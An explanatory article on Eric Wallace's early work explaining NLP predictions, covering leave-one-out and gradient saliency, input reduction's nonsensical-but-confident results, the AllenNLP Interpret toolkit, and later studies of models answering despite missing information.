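# Eric Wallace's early interpretability work: input reduction and AllenNLP Interpret

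## Background: explaining one prediction by the importance of its words

Eric Wallace is a machine-learning researcher whose early work, from 2018 to 2020, was on explaining individual predictions of language-processing models. He began it as an undergraduate at the University of Maryland, with the graduate student Shi Feng and the computer scientist Jordan Boyd-Graber. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) introduced input reduction, which deletes unimportant words from an input for as long as the prediction stays the same. By 2019 Wallace was at the Allen Institute for AI, where he led development of a toolkit for explaining predictions with Matt Gardner, Sameer Singh of the University of California, Irvine, and three other co-authors. He then did a PhD at UC Berkeley under Dan Klein and Dawn Song. A University of Pennsylvania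 notice for a talk in March 2026 lists him as a researcher at OpenAI, working to make language models safer, more robust and more private.

The work starts from a question that *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) puts in the words of a puzzled developer: "why did my model make this prediction?" The answer was often easy to find with older text classifiers, because they had a weight for each feature that a person could read. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) points out that neural networks instead represent text as vectors and pass them through many layers of non-linear transformations, so it is hard to tell from the numbers when a model will go wrong, or why.

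*Interpreting Predictions of NLP Models*, a 2020 tutorial by Wallace, Gardner and Singh, lists several other ways to study a model, including error analysis over a whole dataset and "probing", which tests whether a model's internal vectors carry some property such as part of speech. Those methods describe a model in general, but finding out whether a sentiment model called one review positive because of the word "wonderful" or because of the director's name requires an explanation of that one prediction. The explanation also has to be faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model relied on. A highlighted "wonderful" looks sensible to a reader whether or not the model used the word, so plausibility is weak evidence of faithfulness.

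### Embeddings, confidence and saliency maps

A neural network computes with numbers, so it first replaces each word with a word embedding, a list of numbers, often a few hundred long, that it looks up for that word. Training tends to give similar embeddings to words that occur in similar contexts. The network combines the embeddings of a sentence to produce a probability for every possible label. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) defines the prediction as the label with the highest probability, and the model's confidence as that probability. A sentiment model that gives 0.90 to "positive" and 0.10 to "negative" predicts "positive" with a confidence of 0.90.

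An explanation method gives each input word an importance, a number for how much the word contributes to the prediction. A saliency map (some papers call it a heatmap) displays the sentence with each word shaded by its importance. The name comes from image recognition, where Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, shaded the pixels of a photograph by how much they influenced the score for a class such as "dog". The hard part is computing the importance, and two methods for doing so matter for Wallace's work.

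### Leave-one-out importance

The more direct method is to delete a word and watch what happens. If x is the sentence, y the label that the model predicts for it, and f(y | x) the probability that the model gives to that label, then the importance of the word x_i is

g(x_i | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without x_i)

The label y stays fixed, even if the model would predict a different label for the shortened sentence. A word has positive importance if deleting it lowers the probability of y.

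Take the sentence "a terribly charming film" and a sentiment model that predicts "positive". The numbers in this table are invented.

| Word deleted | Text that remains | Probability of "positive" | Importance of the deleted word |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | a terribly charming film | 0.90 | |
| a | terribly charming film | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| terribly | a charming film | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| charming | a terribly film | 0.15 | 0.75 |
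| film | a terribly charming | 0.88 | 0.02 |

A saliency map would shade "charming" heavily and leave "a" and "film" almost blank. The four values add up to 0.72, but they don't have to match the confidence of 0.90, because each one measures the effect of removing a single word while the other three stay in place.

"Terribly" gets a negative importance, as if it counted against the prediction, although a reader would say that it strengthens the praise. This also happens with real models. Wallace and colleagues made 66 test sentences by taking positive film reviews containing "great", replacing that word with "awesome", "wonderful" or "impressive", and putting "terribly" in front. They then ranked the words of each sentence from most negative importance to most positive. Under leave-one-out, "terribly" had an average rank of 1.68, where 1 is the most negative. The model may really have treated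 "terribly" as a bad sign, in which case the importance scores were faithful and the model was wrong. Or its confidence may have changed only because a word was missing. Leave-one-out alone cannot show which explanation is right. Wallace and his colleagues suspected the second, because they thought the confidence reacted too strongly to unimportant changes in the input.

The method goes back to Li and colleagues, who measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the *correct* label. Their scores show which words help a model to be right, which makes them suitable for error analysis. For example, in the positive film-review sentence "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", the word "skip" had a strongly negative score because the model did better without it. Li and colleagues found whole categories of such errors, including ironic sentences and sentences that concede a virtue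 before complaining. Feng and Wallace instead used the label that the model predicts, which fits the question of why the model gave its answer, whether right or wrong.

### One gradient in place of many deletions

Leave-one-out is slow because the model has to process a new sentence from the start for each deleted word, so a sentence of n words needs n runs on top of the original one. This is manageable for a single explanation in the film-review data, where test sentences average about 20 words. It becomes a burden for a long document, and more so for a procedure like input reduction, which has to recompute the importances after every deletion.

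The input gradient measures how fast the model's output changes as a word's embedding changes slightly. It has one number for each number in the embedding. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to compute gradients during training, gives the input gradients for all the words in a single backward pass. Feng and colleagues could therefore replace n runs with one forward and one backward pass, however long the sentence was.

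To get from a gradient to an importance, hold every other word fixed and treat the confidence as a function of one embedding v_i. Close to its present value, a straight line approximates that function:

f(v) ≈ f(v_i) + gradient · (v − v_i)

The dot means that one multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. Now let a list of zeros stand in for the deleted word. Setting v to zero and rearranging gives

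f(v_i) − f(0) ≈ gradient · v_i

The left side is the drop in confidence when the word's embedding is set to zero, which is close to what leave-one-out measures. The right side is the dot product of the word's embedding and the gradient of the output. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "charming" has the two-number embedding (0.5, −1.0) and the gradient (0.8, −0.2). Its estimated importance is then 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60, compared with the 0.75 in the table, which came from actually deleting the word.

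The gap arises because this is a first-order approximation, which follows the slope at one point and ignores any bend in the curve. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so the curve tends to flatten near that limit. A model with a confidence of 0.99 may have a tiny gradient for a word whose deletion would still overturn the prediction. A list of zeros is also an imperfect stand-in for deletion, since deleting a word moves the later words forward.

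Li and colleagues had already objected to gradient-based importance on these grounds, calling it an "overly strong assumption" that a model's score is a linear combination of its inputs. Feng and Wallace responded with a practical result, reporting that in their experiments the approximation selected the same words for removal as an exhaustive search by actual deletion. This is good support for using it, as they did, to find the *least* important word at each step. It does not establish that the estimated sizes are right for the important words, which receive most of the shading in a saliency map and for which a straight line has further to go before it reaches zero.

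Saliency maps can also use the gradient in a second form. Simonyan and colleagues ignored its sign and used only its magnitude, which ranks pixels by how little they need to change to affect the score most. This measures sensitivity, whereas the dot product estimates the effect of removal, and the two can rank the same inputs differently. Image saliency maps could be checked against object locations marked in the images. Simonyan's group used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet competition, with a network trained only on image labels. Their error rate was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for a winner that had training in localisation, so the maps evidently carried information about where the object was. Text has no equally convenient check, and in 2018 there was no standard measure of a good explanation. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber relied largely on inspecting examples,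 and added counts where they could.

### Three tasks

Sentiment analysis makes for simple illustrations, but Feng and colleagues ran their main experiments on three tasks in which the model receives a pair of inputs:

- SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, supplies a paragraph and a question, and the model has to mark the stretch of the paragraph that answers the question.
- SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, supplies two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model has to say whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open.
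- VQA, short for visual question answering, supplies an image and a question about it, such as what colour a flower is.

For SNLI and VQA, the confidence is a single probability, as in the sentiment example. The SQuAD model predicts the start and end of the answer separately, so it has two probabilities.

### Adversarial examples and overconfidence

By 2018 researchers were also wary of these models because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model errs. The best-known cases came from image recognition, where changes to the pixels too faint for a person to notice could change the predicted label. Changes to text can't be invisible in this way, because a word is either the same word or a different one. Researchers therefore looked for edits that would not mislead a human reader, such as paraphrases or irrelevant added sentences. Models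 can also fail in this way without an attacker. Feng and Wallace cited work by Yonatan Belinkov and Yonatan Bisk in which common misspellings broke machine translation systems.

Methods for explaining predictions and methods for attacking models share many techniques. A gradient that identifies the word with the most influence on a prediction also identifies a promising word to change in an attack. Li and colleagues still distinguished the two, arguing that adversarial examples reveal a model's flaws but are usually ill suited to interpreting how it reaches a decision. Yet one method in their own paper resembled an attack, because it searched for the smallest set of words whose deletion would flip the prediction.

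Ian Goodfellow and colleagues used the term "rubbish examples" for inputs, such as pure noise, that a person would assign to no class but that a network may still classify with high confidence. They attributed both rubbish examples and adversarial examples to the surprisingly linear behaviour of neural networks.

Rubbish examples are an extreme case of overconfidence. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about nine in ten of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern neural networks had confidence far above their accuracy, even on ordinary test data. One explanation was overfitting. The usual training objective, maximum likelihood, rewards a model for giving the correct label a probability closer to 1. Late in training, a model can keep improving on this objective by making its probabilities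 more extreme, without becoming more accurate on new examples.

That accounts for ordinary inputs. Boyd-Graber gave a simpler explanation for nonsense in the University of Maryland's *New Method Peeks Inside the “Black Box” of Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the input-reduction paper. Researchers train models on real questions and sentences, and "the models don't know that they should be confused" by anything else. The form of the output adds to the problem, because a classifier's probabilities have to add up to 1 across the available labels, and SNLI has no fourth label for a hypothesis that makes no sense.

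Guo's group proposed correcting a trained model's confidence by rescaling its probabilities on a small held-out dataset until confidence matches accuracy. This adjusts the whole distribution of confidences but, as Feng and colleagues observed, does not correct the model on a specific input that deserves no confidence.

Word importance has the same weakness, because both methods depend on the model's confidence. Leave-one-out takes the confidence on the full sentence and subtracts the confidence on the sentence with a word deleted. A sentiment model's training data is unlikely to contain anything like "A terribly film", so there is little reason to trust the probability the model produces for it. If that probability stays high when it should fall, the deleted word gets an importance near zero, no matter how much a human reader would have needed it.

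## Input reduction: models that keep their answer when the question is gone

A saliency map highlights the words with the highest importance scores. Feng and colleagues instead deleted the words with the lowest scores. If the scores are accurate, the few words that remain should explain the prediction.

### The procedure

Input reduction has four steps:

1. Run the model on the full input and record its prediction, whether or not it is correct.
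2. Compute the importance of each remaining word from the input gradient.
3. Delete the word with the lowest importance and run the model again.
4. If the prediction is still the same, return to step 2. If it has changed, restore the last word and stop.

Input reduction removes words only from the question in SQuAD and VQA, and only from the hypothesis in SNLI. The paragraph, image or premise stays whole. On SQuAD, the model must select exactly the same answer span as before. Its accuracy on the reduced inputs therefore equals its accuracy on the originals by construction, so the reduced-input accuracy isn't evidence of anything.

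Deleting the single least important word each time can end the process early, because deleting that word may change the prediction when deleting another would not. Feng and colleagues wanted the shortest inputs they could find, so they added beam search, which follows several partly shortened versions at once. At each step the search may delete any of the k least important words, where k is the beam size. They set k to 5 because larger beams gave similar results, and reduced it as the input shrank. For an input of L words, the beam size is the smaller of 5 and L − 3, but never below 1, so a six-word question has three candidates for deletion.

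The search often left only one or two words. One SQuAD paragraph describes how Nikola Tesla used money from John Jacob Astor IV, and the question is "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When the question was reduced to "did", the model still answered "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. In an SNLI example, the premise describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" was reduced to "dancing". The model still predicted "contradiction", although the premise does not contradict "dancing", and its confidence fell from 0.977 to 0.706. Across whole datasets, confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

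### A question about the Broncos

A full reduction path shows when the question stops making sense. One SQuAD example uses a paragraph about where two American football teams prepared for the Super Bowl. The Panthers used a practice facility at San Jose State, and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The model gave the correct answer, Stanford University, at every step as words were removed from the question.

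| Question at this step | Confidence (start, end) | Word deleted next |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91, 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94, 0.90 | the |
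| Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 | Where |
| did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 | |

The first deletion removes the team's name, which makes the question unanswerable. The model's confidence stays near 0.9 through that deletion and the next four, and drops only when "Where" is deleted. The model may have been matching "Where … practice" to "practiced at" in the paragraph without using the team's name.

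On that reading, the low importance of "Broncos" was faithful to the model. Feng and colleagues likewise attributed the fault to the model rather than the explanation method, and pointed out that a leave-one-out saliency map of the full question would already have revealed it by leaving "Broncos" unshaded. Input reduction can also reveal faults that appear only after several deletions, which leave-one-out misses because it deletes only a single word from the original sentence each time.

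### Human readers

To check that the reduced inputs were nonsense, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. One group of crowd workers did the task with the original inputs and another with the reduced ones. Workers also saw each original beside two shortened versions of equal length, one made by input reduction and one by deleting random words, and chose the better version. The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which measure word overlap between the given answer and the correct one; the rest are percentages.

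| Task | Human score, original | Human score, reduced | Preferred the reduced input to the random one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 53.7 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 | 42.3 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.6 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 49.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 61.6 |

Workers' accuracy fell sharply on SQuAD, VQA and the entailment class. It barely fell on the neutral class, but people had done poorly there to begin with, and they are likely to answer "can't tell" when a hypothesis has only one or two words. Accuracy on contradiction held up fairly well. If workers had ignored the text and guessed, their accuracies on the three SNLI classes would have added up to about 100, whichever label they favoured, but the actual total was 141. The reduced hypotheses therefore still carried some information about the label, and the claim in the paper's abstract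 that they support no label is too strong for SNLI.

Feng and colleagues described people's choices between reduced and random versions as almost fifty-fifty. That fits SQuAD and two of the SNLI classes, but people leaned towards the reduced version on VQA and the random version on SNLI's entailment class.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether the effect was specific to one network. They took 50 reduced SNLI inputs from each class, all generated with one model, and gave them to a second model with a different architecture. The second model made the same prediction 81.3 per cent of the time. A quirk of one network's weights would be unlikely to carry over so well, so the two models had probably learned something in common from the same training data.

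### Overconfidence and shifting importance

One of the two explanations Feng and colleagues gave is the overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs described above. Reduced inputs fit Goodfellow's definition of rubbish examples, but each is made from a valid sentence with only a few deletions.

Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on copies of the SQuAD model saved after each pass through the training data. The early copies gave similar results to the later ones, so the problem did not come from overfitting late in training, and stopping sooner would not have fixed it. The researchers concluded that the training objective had to change.

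The other explanation is that the importance scores change as words are deleted. Repeated deletion can therefore leave nonsense, even though leave-one-out tends to pick sensible words on a full sentence. One SQuAD question was "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" After the first deletion, "advertisement" was the most important word. The search then removed "QuickBooks", the least important word at that point. "Advertisement" then became the least important word, so the search removed it next.

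The approximation from the previous section shows how this can happen. Deleting word j lowers the confidence by about gradient_j · v_j, which is small, because the procedure chose j for that reason. The estimated importance of another word i is gradient_i · v_i, and deleting j changes it by about

−v_i · (M_ij v_j)

where M_ij holds the second derivatives, which record how fast the gradient for word i changes as the embedding of word j changes. Nothing forces this term to be small when the drop in confidence is small. Feng and colleagues called the effect second-order sensitivity. In a model that simply adds up a score for each word, M_ij would be zero and the importances would stay put. A saliency map invites that additive reading, which is misleading for a network that combines words in non-linear ways. Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues had produced similar shifts in image saliency maps by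 searching for changes that would cause them, whereas here the shifts came from deleting the least important word.

### Training for uncertainty on reduced inputs

If the model is too sure of itself on broken questions, one remedy is to train it to be unsure of them. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on the whole training set, collected the shortest versions of each input, and fine-tuned the model to maximise

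Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

The first sum is the usual maximum-likelihood objective over ordinary training examples x with their correct labels y. The second runs over the reduced inputs x̃. H is entropy, −Σ p log p over the labels, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly. For SNLI's three labels, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of about 0.39, and an even split has 1.10. The weight λ on the second sum was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA. Training alternated between two batches of ordinary examples and two of reduced ones.

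| Task | Mean words left after reduction, original model | Mean words left, fine-tuned model | Change in accuracy on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 4.97 | 77.4 to 78.0 |
| SNLI | 1.50 | 2.20 | none (85.7) |
| VQA | 2.30 | 2.87 | 61.6 to 61.5 |

Accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changed, and input reduction now stopped earlier. The Tesla question reduced to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52, instead of to "did". As a baseline, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned on inputs shortened to the same lengths by deleting random words. This neither improved accuracy nor made the reduced inputs longer, so the benefit came from the particular fragments on which the model had been overconfident.

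A second round of human tests gave a more mixed result. Human F1 on SQuAD rose from 31.7 to 51.6, and accuracy on VQA rose from 40.6 to 51.9 per cent, though some gain was expected because the inputs were longer. The comparison with random deletions controls for length. In that comparison, the preference for the reduced version rose from 53.7 to 62.8 per cent on SQuAD and by seven or eight points on each SNLI class, but barely changed on VQA (61.6 to 61.9 per cent). On SNLI's entailment class, the preference only reached an even split, and human accuracy was still just 32.4 per cent. Accuracy on the neutral class fell from 52.7 to 50.5 per cent. The repair worked best on SQuAD and did little for SNLI, where a typical reduced hypothesis still had about two words.

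### Misplaced confidence or a real pattern

None of the three models could decline to answer. The SQuAD model had to select a span of the paragraph, just as the SNLI model had to choose one of three labels, so it would give an answer even to an empty question. The unchanged answer is therefore less informative than the model's confidence in it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which adds more than 50,000 unanswerable questions that resemble answerable ones and requires systems to abstain on them. A strong system that scored 86 per cent F1 on the old version scored 66 per cent on the new one.

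Input reduction is also a search that keeps only deletions that leave the prediction unchanged. It shows that ordinary questions contain fragments that preserve the model's answer, but not that a model would treat any incomplete question the same way. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) instead deleted words by a fixed rule based on part of speech, keeping only nouns and numbers at the stricter levels, and the accuracy of eight recent language models collapsed.

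A more basic objection is that the surviving words may be real evidence. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied a similar backward search to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They masked 95 per cent of each image and kept the pixels that mattered most to the network's confidence. A network trained on whole images classified the masked images with 92.5 per cent accuracy, the same as on full images, and with slightly more confidence. Four people averaged 19.2 per cent on the masked images, against 10 per cent for guessing.

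So far, this matches what Feng's group found. Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on only the 5 per cent remnants, and these also reached about 92.5 per cent accuracy on the remnants of test images. Networks trained on random 5 per cent selections reached only about 50 per cent. Carter's group concluded that the remnants contain valid statistical patterns of the benchmark, which people cannot see but which predict the label. They also noted that Feng's group had not tested whether this was true of text.

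Their retraining experiment has a loophole because a trained network chose which pixels to keep in each image based on its own predicted class. The choice itself could pass that prediction on to the new network, for example through the positions of the remaining pixels. The new networks matched the old one's accuracy almost exactly, which is equally to be expected if the prediction was passed on this way or if the patterns are real.

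For text, the evidence is indirect. The 81.3 per cent agreement between two SNLI models points to patterns in the data, and other researchers had already found dataset artifacts in SNLI hypotheses. Feng and colleagues knew of that work but mainly blamed poor uncertainty estimates. The two accounts are compatible. A SQuAD model might learn which phrases in a paragraph people tend to ask about. That pattern would be useful for real questions, but it could not justify a confidence of 0.91 when the whole question is "did".

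### Language models that are free to decline

Today's language models write free text, so they can reply that something is missing, but experiments that shorten their prompts still find a lot of unnecessary text. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) started from a 1,749-character worked example that showed a model how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. They deleted pieces as long as the output on two test requests stayed the same. Across six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, they could delete 65.3 per cent of the text on average, with a range from 38 to 87 per cent. This shows redundancy rather than misplaced confidence, because the test requests stayed intact and the models still had what they needed to answer.

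A closer parallel is *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), which reversed the VQA experiment by keeping the question and withholding the image. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 described the absent image, with no sign of doubt, more than 60 per cent of the time on average. On six benchmarks, four such models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy without the images. As with CIFAR-10, the benchmarks are part of the reason. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, and it beat both the leading models and radiologists on the held-out test set. But the models did worse when they were told there was no image and asked to guess, so the wording of the prompt also affected their performance.

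Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, replaced the task description with "xxxx" in three simulated environments and told the models that they could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol still took an action in 81.3 per cent of responses in a household, 36.7 per cent in a science environment and 94.6 per cent in an online shop. Some of those actions may have been reasonable exploration. But in the household, the rate was 99.7 per cent when the preceding steps suggested an obvious next move and 28.9 per cent when they left the choice open, so the model was evidently relying on the surrounding context in place of the missing goal.

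In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that leading models abstained on only 18.6 to 41.4 per cent of under-specified questions. The models sometimes identified the missing information in their written reasoning but answered anyway, so the 2018 explanation, that nothing in the model registers what is missing, does not account for every case. After training that rewarded abstention, one model identified the missing information in 77.8 per cent of cases and abstained in 63.6 per cent.

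Models do much better when a fact is plainly absent from a short passage. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, altered SQuAD questions to ask for such facts, and three small open models pointed this out 94 to 98 per cent of the time. On arithmetic problems, models flagged an unsupported premise 8 to 30 percentage points less often if it contained a number they could calculate with. Madiraju cautions that accepting the asker's premise can be legitimate, since the prompt contained no instruction to reject it.

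The 2018 repair also has a modern counterpart in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026). The paper traces the invented images to a training objective that never covers inputs without valid evidence, which is close to what Feng's group wrote about broken questions. Its main remedy is to show each training question with its proper image, and also with a blank image and two wrong ones, for which the model is trained to decline. Across ten base models, the rate of unsupported answers fell from 45–88 per cent to 3–18 per cent. Generic refusal training did not have this effect, just as random deletions had not helped in 2018. However, four training runs of one model wrongly declined between 3.5 and 25 per cent of questions whose image was valid.

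## AllenNLP Interpret and the 2020 tutorial

In 2019, developers who wanted to try input reduction or saliency maps on their own language models often had to write the code themselves. Plenty of explanation code was freely available, but Wallace and colleagues wrote in the toolkit paper that most of it handled images, worked for a single model or task, or covered only a few methods. As a result, developers rarely looked at explanations, and researchers could not easily test a new explanation method on several models.

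Their toolkit, AllenNLP Interpret, extended AllenNLP, an open-source library from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) for building language-processing models. The toolkit initially covered six tasks: reading comprehension, filling in a masked word, text classification, textual entailment (the SNLI task), finding names, and working out which phrases refer to the same thing. Anyone could type a sentence into the online demos and see an explanation. In November 2019, Wallace and colleagues won the best-demo award for the toolkit at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing.

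### Three saliency methods

The toolkit's saliency maps use the gradient of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. For a classifier, the loss is −log f(y | x), where f(y | x) is the probability of the model's predicted label y, as in the 2018 work. Using the loss instead of the confidence makes little difference here, because the gradient of −log f is the gradient of f divided by −f. Since f is the same for every word in the sentence, ranking the words by the size of their gradients gives the same order either way.

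The plain-gradient method computes this gradient once, which gives a list of numbers for each word. The toolkit reduces each list to one number by taking its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares. Like the image maps of Simonyan and colleagues, the result shows the size of the sensitivity to each word but not its sign, so it could shade "terribly" and "charming" alike in "a terribly charming film".

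Integrated gradients, a method by Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with the flattening described earlier, where a very confident model has a tiny gradient even for a decisive word. It scales all the embeddings up from zero to their real values and averages the gradient along the way. In its original form, the importance of word i is

v_i · ∫₀¹ gradient_i(αv) dα

where αv is the sentence with every embedding multiplied by α. Suppose that a one-word review takes a model's confidence from 0.50 at α = 0 to 0.99 at α = 1 along the S-shaped curve typical of classifiers. At the end of the path the curve is nearly flat, and the plain gradient gives the word an importance of only about 0.05. Averaging over the whole path gives 0.49, the full rise in confidence.

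With several words, the importances add up to the total change between the all-zero input and the real one. The toolkit paper describes taking the L2 norm for this method too, so the importances no longer add up exactly to that change. A more basic weakness is that the method, like leave-one-out, relies on the model's behaviour on inputs unlike anything in its training data, since a sentence with half-strength embeddings isn't a real sentence.

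SmoothGrad instead addresses the problem that gradients can change sharply between nearly identical inputs. It adds small random noise to every embedding, computes the gradient, repeats this many times and averages the results.

### Two methods that edit the input

HotFlip, which Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces words until the prediction changes. According to AllenNLP's documentation, the toolkit repeatedly picks the word whose gradient has the largest norm and uses a gradient-based estimate to choose a replacement, never changing the same position twice.

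In one example, a sentiment model labeled "an interesting story about two lovers, I would recommend it to anyone!" positive. When HotFlip replaced "anyone" with "inadequate", the label became negative. The new sentence is ungrammatical, and a reader trying to make sense of it might also lean towards negative, so the change is weak evidence that the model made a mistake. It does show that one negative word could outweigh "interesting" and "recommend" in this model.

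Wallace and colleagues also added a targeted version, in which the user chooses the prediction they want. For example, a user can ask which words would have to change for the model to predict "she" for a masked pronoun.

Input reduction works much as it did in 2018, but the default beam size is 3, down from 5. Wallace and colleagues classified it as an adversarial attack because its reduced inputs are usually nonsense that the model still labels with high confidence. This classification is a little awkward, since the documentation describes an attacker as something that tries to change a model's output, and input reduction is meant to keep it the same.

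### From a prediction to a gradient

To work with any AllenNLP model, the toolkit had to cope with outputs as different as a sentiment label and a span of text. It also had to cope with different kinds of embeddings. The solution has four steps:

1. Run the model on the text and record its prediction.
2. Attach that prediction to the text as if it were the correct label.
3. Run the model on this labelled example and obtain the loss.
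4. Backpropagate the loss and collect the gradient at the embedding layer.

With the second step, the toolkit doesn't need separate code to measure confidence in each kind of output. AllenNLP models already returned a loss when given a label, because training requires one. For the last step, the toolkit places a hook on the embedding layer. This small function saves the gradient when the backward pass reaches that layer. It works the same way whether the embeddings come from a simple look-up table or a large pretrained model.

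Some models make several predictions at once. A name tagger might mark a person, an organisation and a location in one sentence, and its loss combines the errors on all of them. The gradient of that loss would mix the reasons for all three tags into one map. The toolkit therefore makes a separate labelled example for each tag. Joachim Wagner explains in a summary of the 2020 tutorial that the code also has to mask the other tags so that they don't contribute to the loss.

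HotFlip needed another workaround for models such as BERT. It searches a table of embeddings for a replacement word, but these models give a word different embeddings in different sentences, so they have no such table of final embeddings. Wallace and colleagues built one from the last layer before a word's embedding starts to depend on the surrounding words.

With this design, developers had to write little code to support a new model. If the demos already covered the task, they changed one line. A new classification task needed a three-line function to turn predictions into labels, five to ten lines to connect the model to the demo, and a web page assembled from templates. Adding SmoothGrad took about ten lines beyond the plain-gradient code. These figures are for models already in AllenNLP. Developers who had built a model outside the library first had to bring it in.

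### "Nurse" and "in downtown"

One of the paper's examples uses BERT, which learns by predicting masked words, to fill in the blank in "The ___ rushed to the emergency room to see her patient." BERT gave "nurse" a probability of 47.1 per cent, "woman" 16.4 and "doctor" 10.0. The plain-gradient map highlighted "her" and "emergency", and Wallace and colleagues concluded that BERT used the gendered pronoun and the hospital word to predict "nurse".

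The map is good evidence that the prediction is sensitive to "her". It does not show that "her" favours "nurse" over "doctor", because the norm discards the direction and the loss concerns only the word "nurse". The map helps choose which word to change in a direct test, which here would be to replace "her" with "his" and compare the two probabilities.

The other example applies input reduction to a name tagger that had found a person, an organisation and a location. Each tag must attach to a word, so the search keeps the name and deletes the words around it. The word "named" was enough to preserve the person tag, "at" was enough for the organisation, and "in downtown" was enough for the location.

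Unlike most of the reduced questions from 2018, these fragments make sense, because a person would also take "in downtown" as a sign that a place name is near. The search stopped before deleting "in downtown", so the name alone was not enough for the location tag.

Wallace and colleagues list this as an example of finding a model's "decision rules", but one sentence is weak evidence for a rule. To establish it, one would have to put "in downtown" next to many words, including people's names, and count how often the model tags a location. The same applies to another of their examples, a sentiment model that wrongly labelled a review positive because of the phrase "tony hawk style".

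### Three questions about a prediction

Wallace, Gardner and Singh taught these methods in a tutorial at EMNLP 2020, held on Zoom on 19 November, and invited anyone to reuse the slides. A University of Washington course used the slides on gradient-based highlighting with slight changes, and a UT Austin lecturer credited the tutorial when explaining LIME, a method described below.

The tutorial organised the field around three questions. The first was which parts of an input led to a prediction. On this question, the tutorial covered the toolkit's methods and LIME, which needs no gradients. LIME deletes random sets of words from the input, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple linear model to the results, counting versions closer to the original more heavily. The linear model's weight for each word measures that word's importance.

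The tutorial's second question was which global rules lead to a prediction, and this part discussed the problem with "in downtown". It covered Anchors, a method that extends a candidate phrase until it almost always produces the same prediction in similar sentences. Wagner notes that such rules hold only near the original example. The tutorial also covered universal adversarial triggers, which apply to any input, and misleading patterns in datasets. For instance, an entailment model may learn to predict "entailment" whenever two sentences share many words.

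The third question was which training examples caused a prediction. The direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model and see whether the prediction changes, but this is impractical for every example in a large dataset. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining, though Wagner notes that they are still slow for large models and datasets. Their advantage is that a developer can act on the answer by correcting or removing a mislabelled example. The toolkit did not offer them in 2019, but Zeyu Liu's later chapter of the AllenNLP guide, in *Interpreting Models*, has a section on them.

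### Gradients and the missing ground truth

In their outline, Wallace and colleagues say they concentrate on gradients because gradients work with any type of model, are easy to compute, and are "(largely) faithful to a model's behavior". The main alternative was attention weights, which many networks use to combine information from different words. These weights are easy to display, but other researchers had argued that they are a poor guide to why a model made its prediction, and many networks don't have them.

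The word "largely" is needed because a gradient describes only very small changes to an embedding, and deleting or replacing a word is a large change. In his summary, Wagner writes that plain-gradient maps do not work well in practice and gives averaging, which the other two saliency methods use, as the remedy.

Deletion also has limits. In Wagner's example, "The movie was mediocre, maybe even bad," the sentence stays negative if either "mediocre" or "bad" is deleted, so leave-one-out may rate both words as unimportant. Testing every combination of words would solve this, but a 20-word sentence has over a million combinations. Word replacement tends to find changes that are nonsensical or too specific, such as replacing "tony" with "cookie-cutter" in the skateboarding review. Wagner adds that the results sometimes help, but developers can rarely work out from them what to fix.

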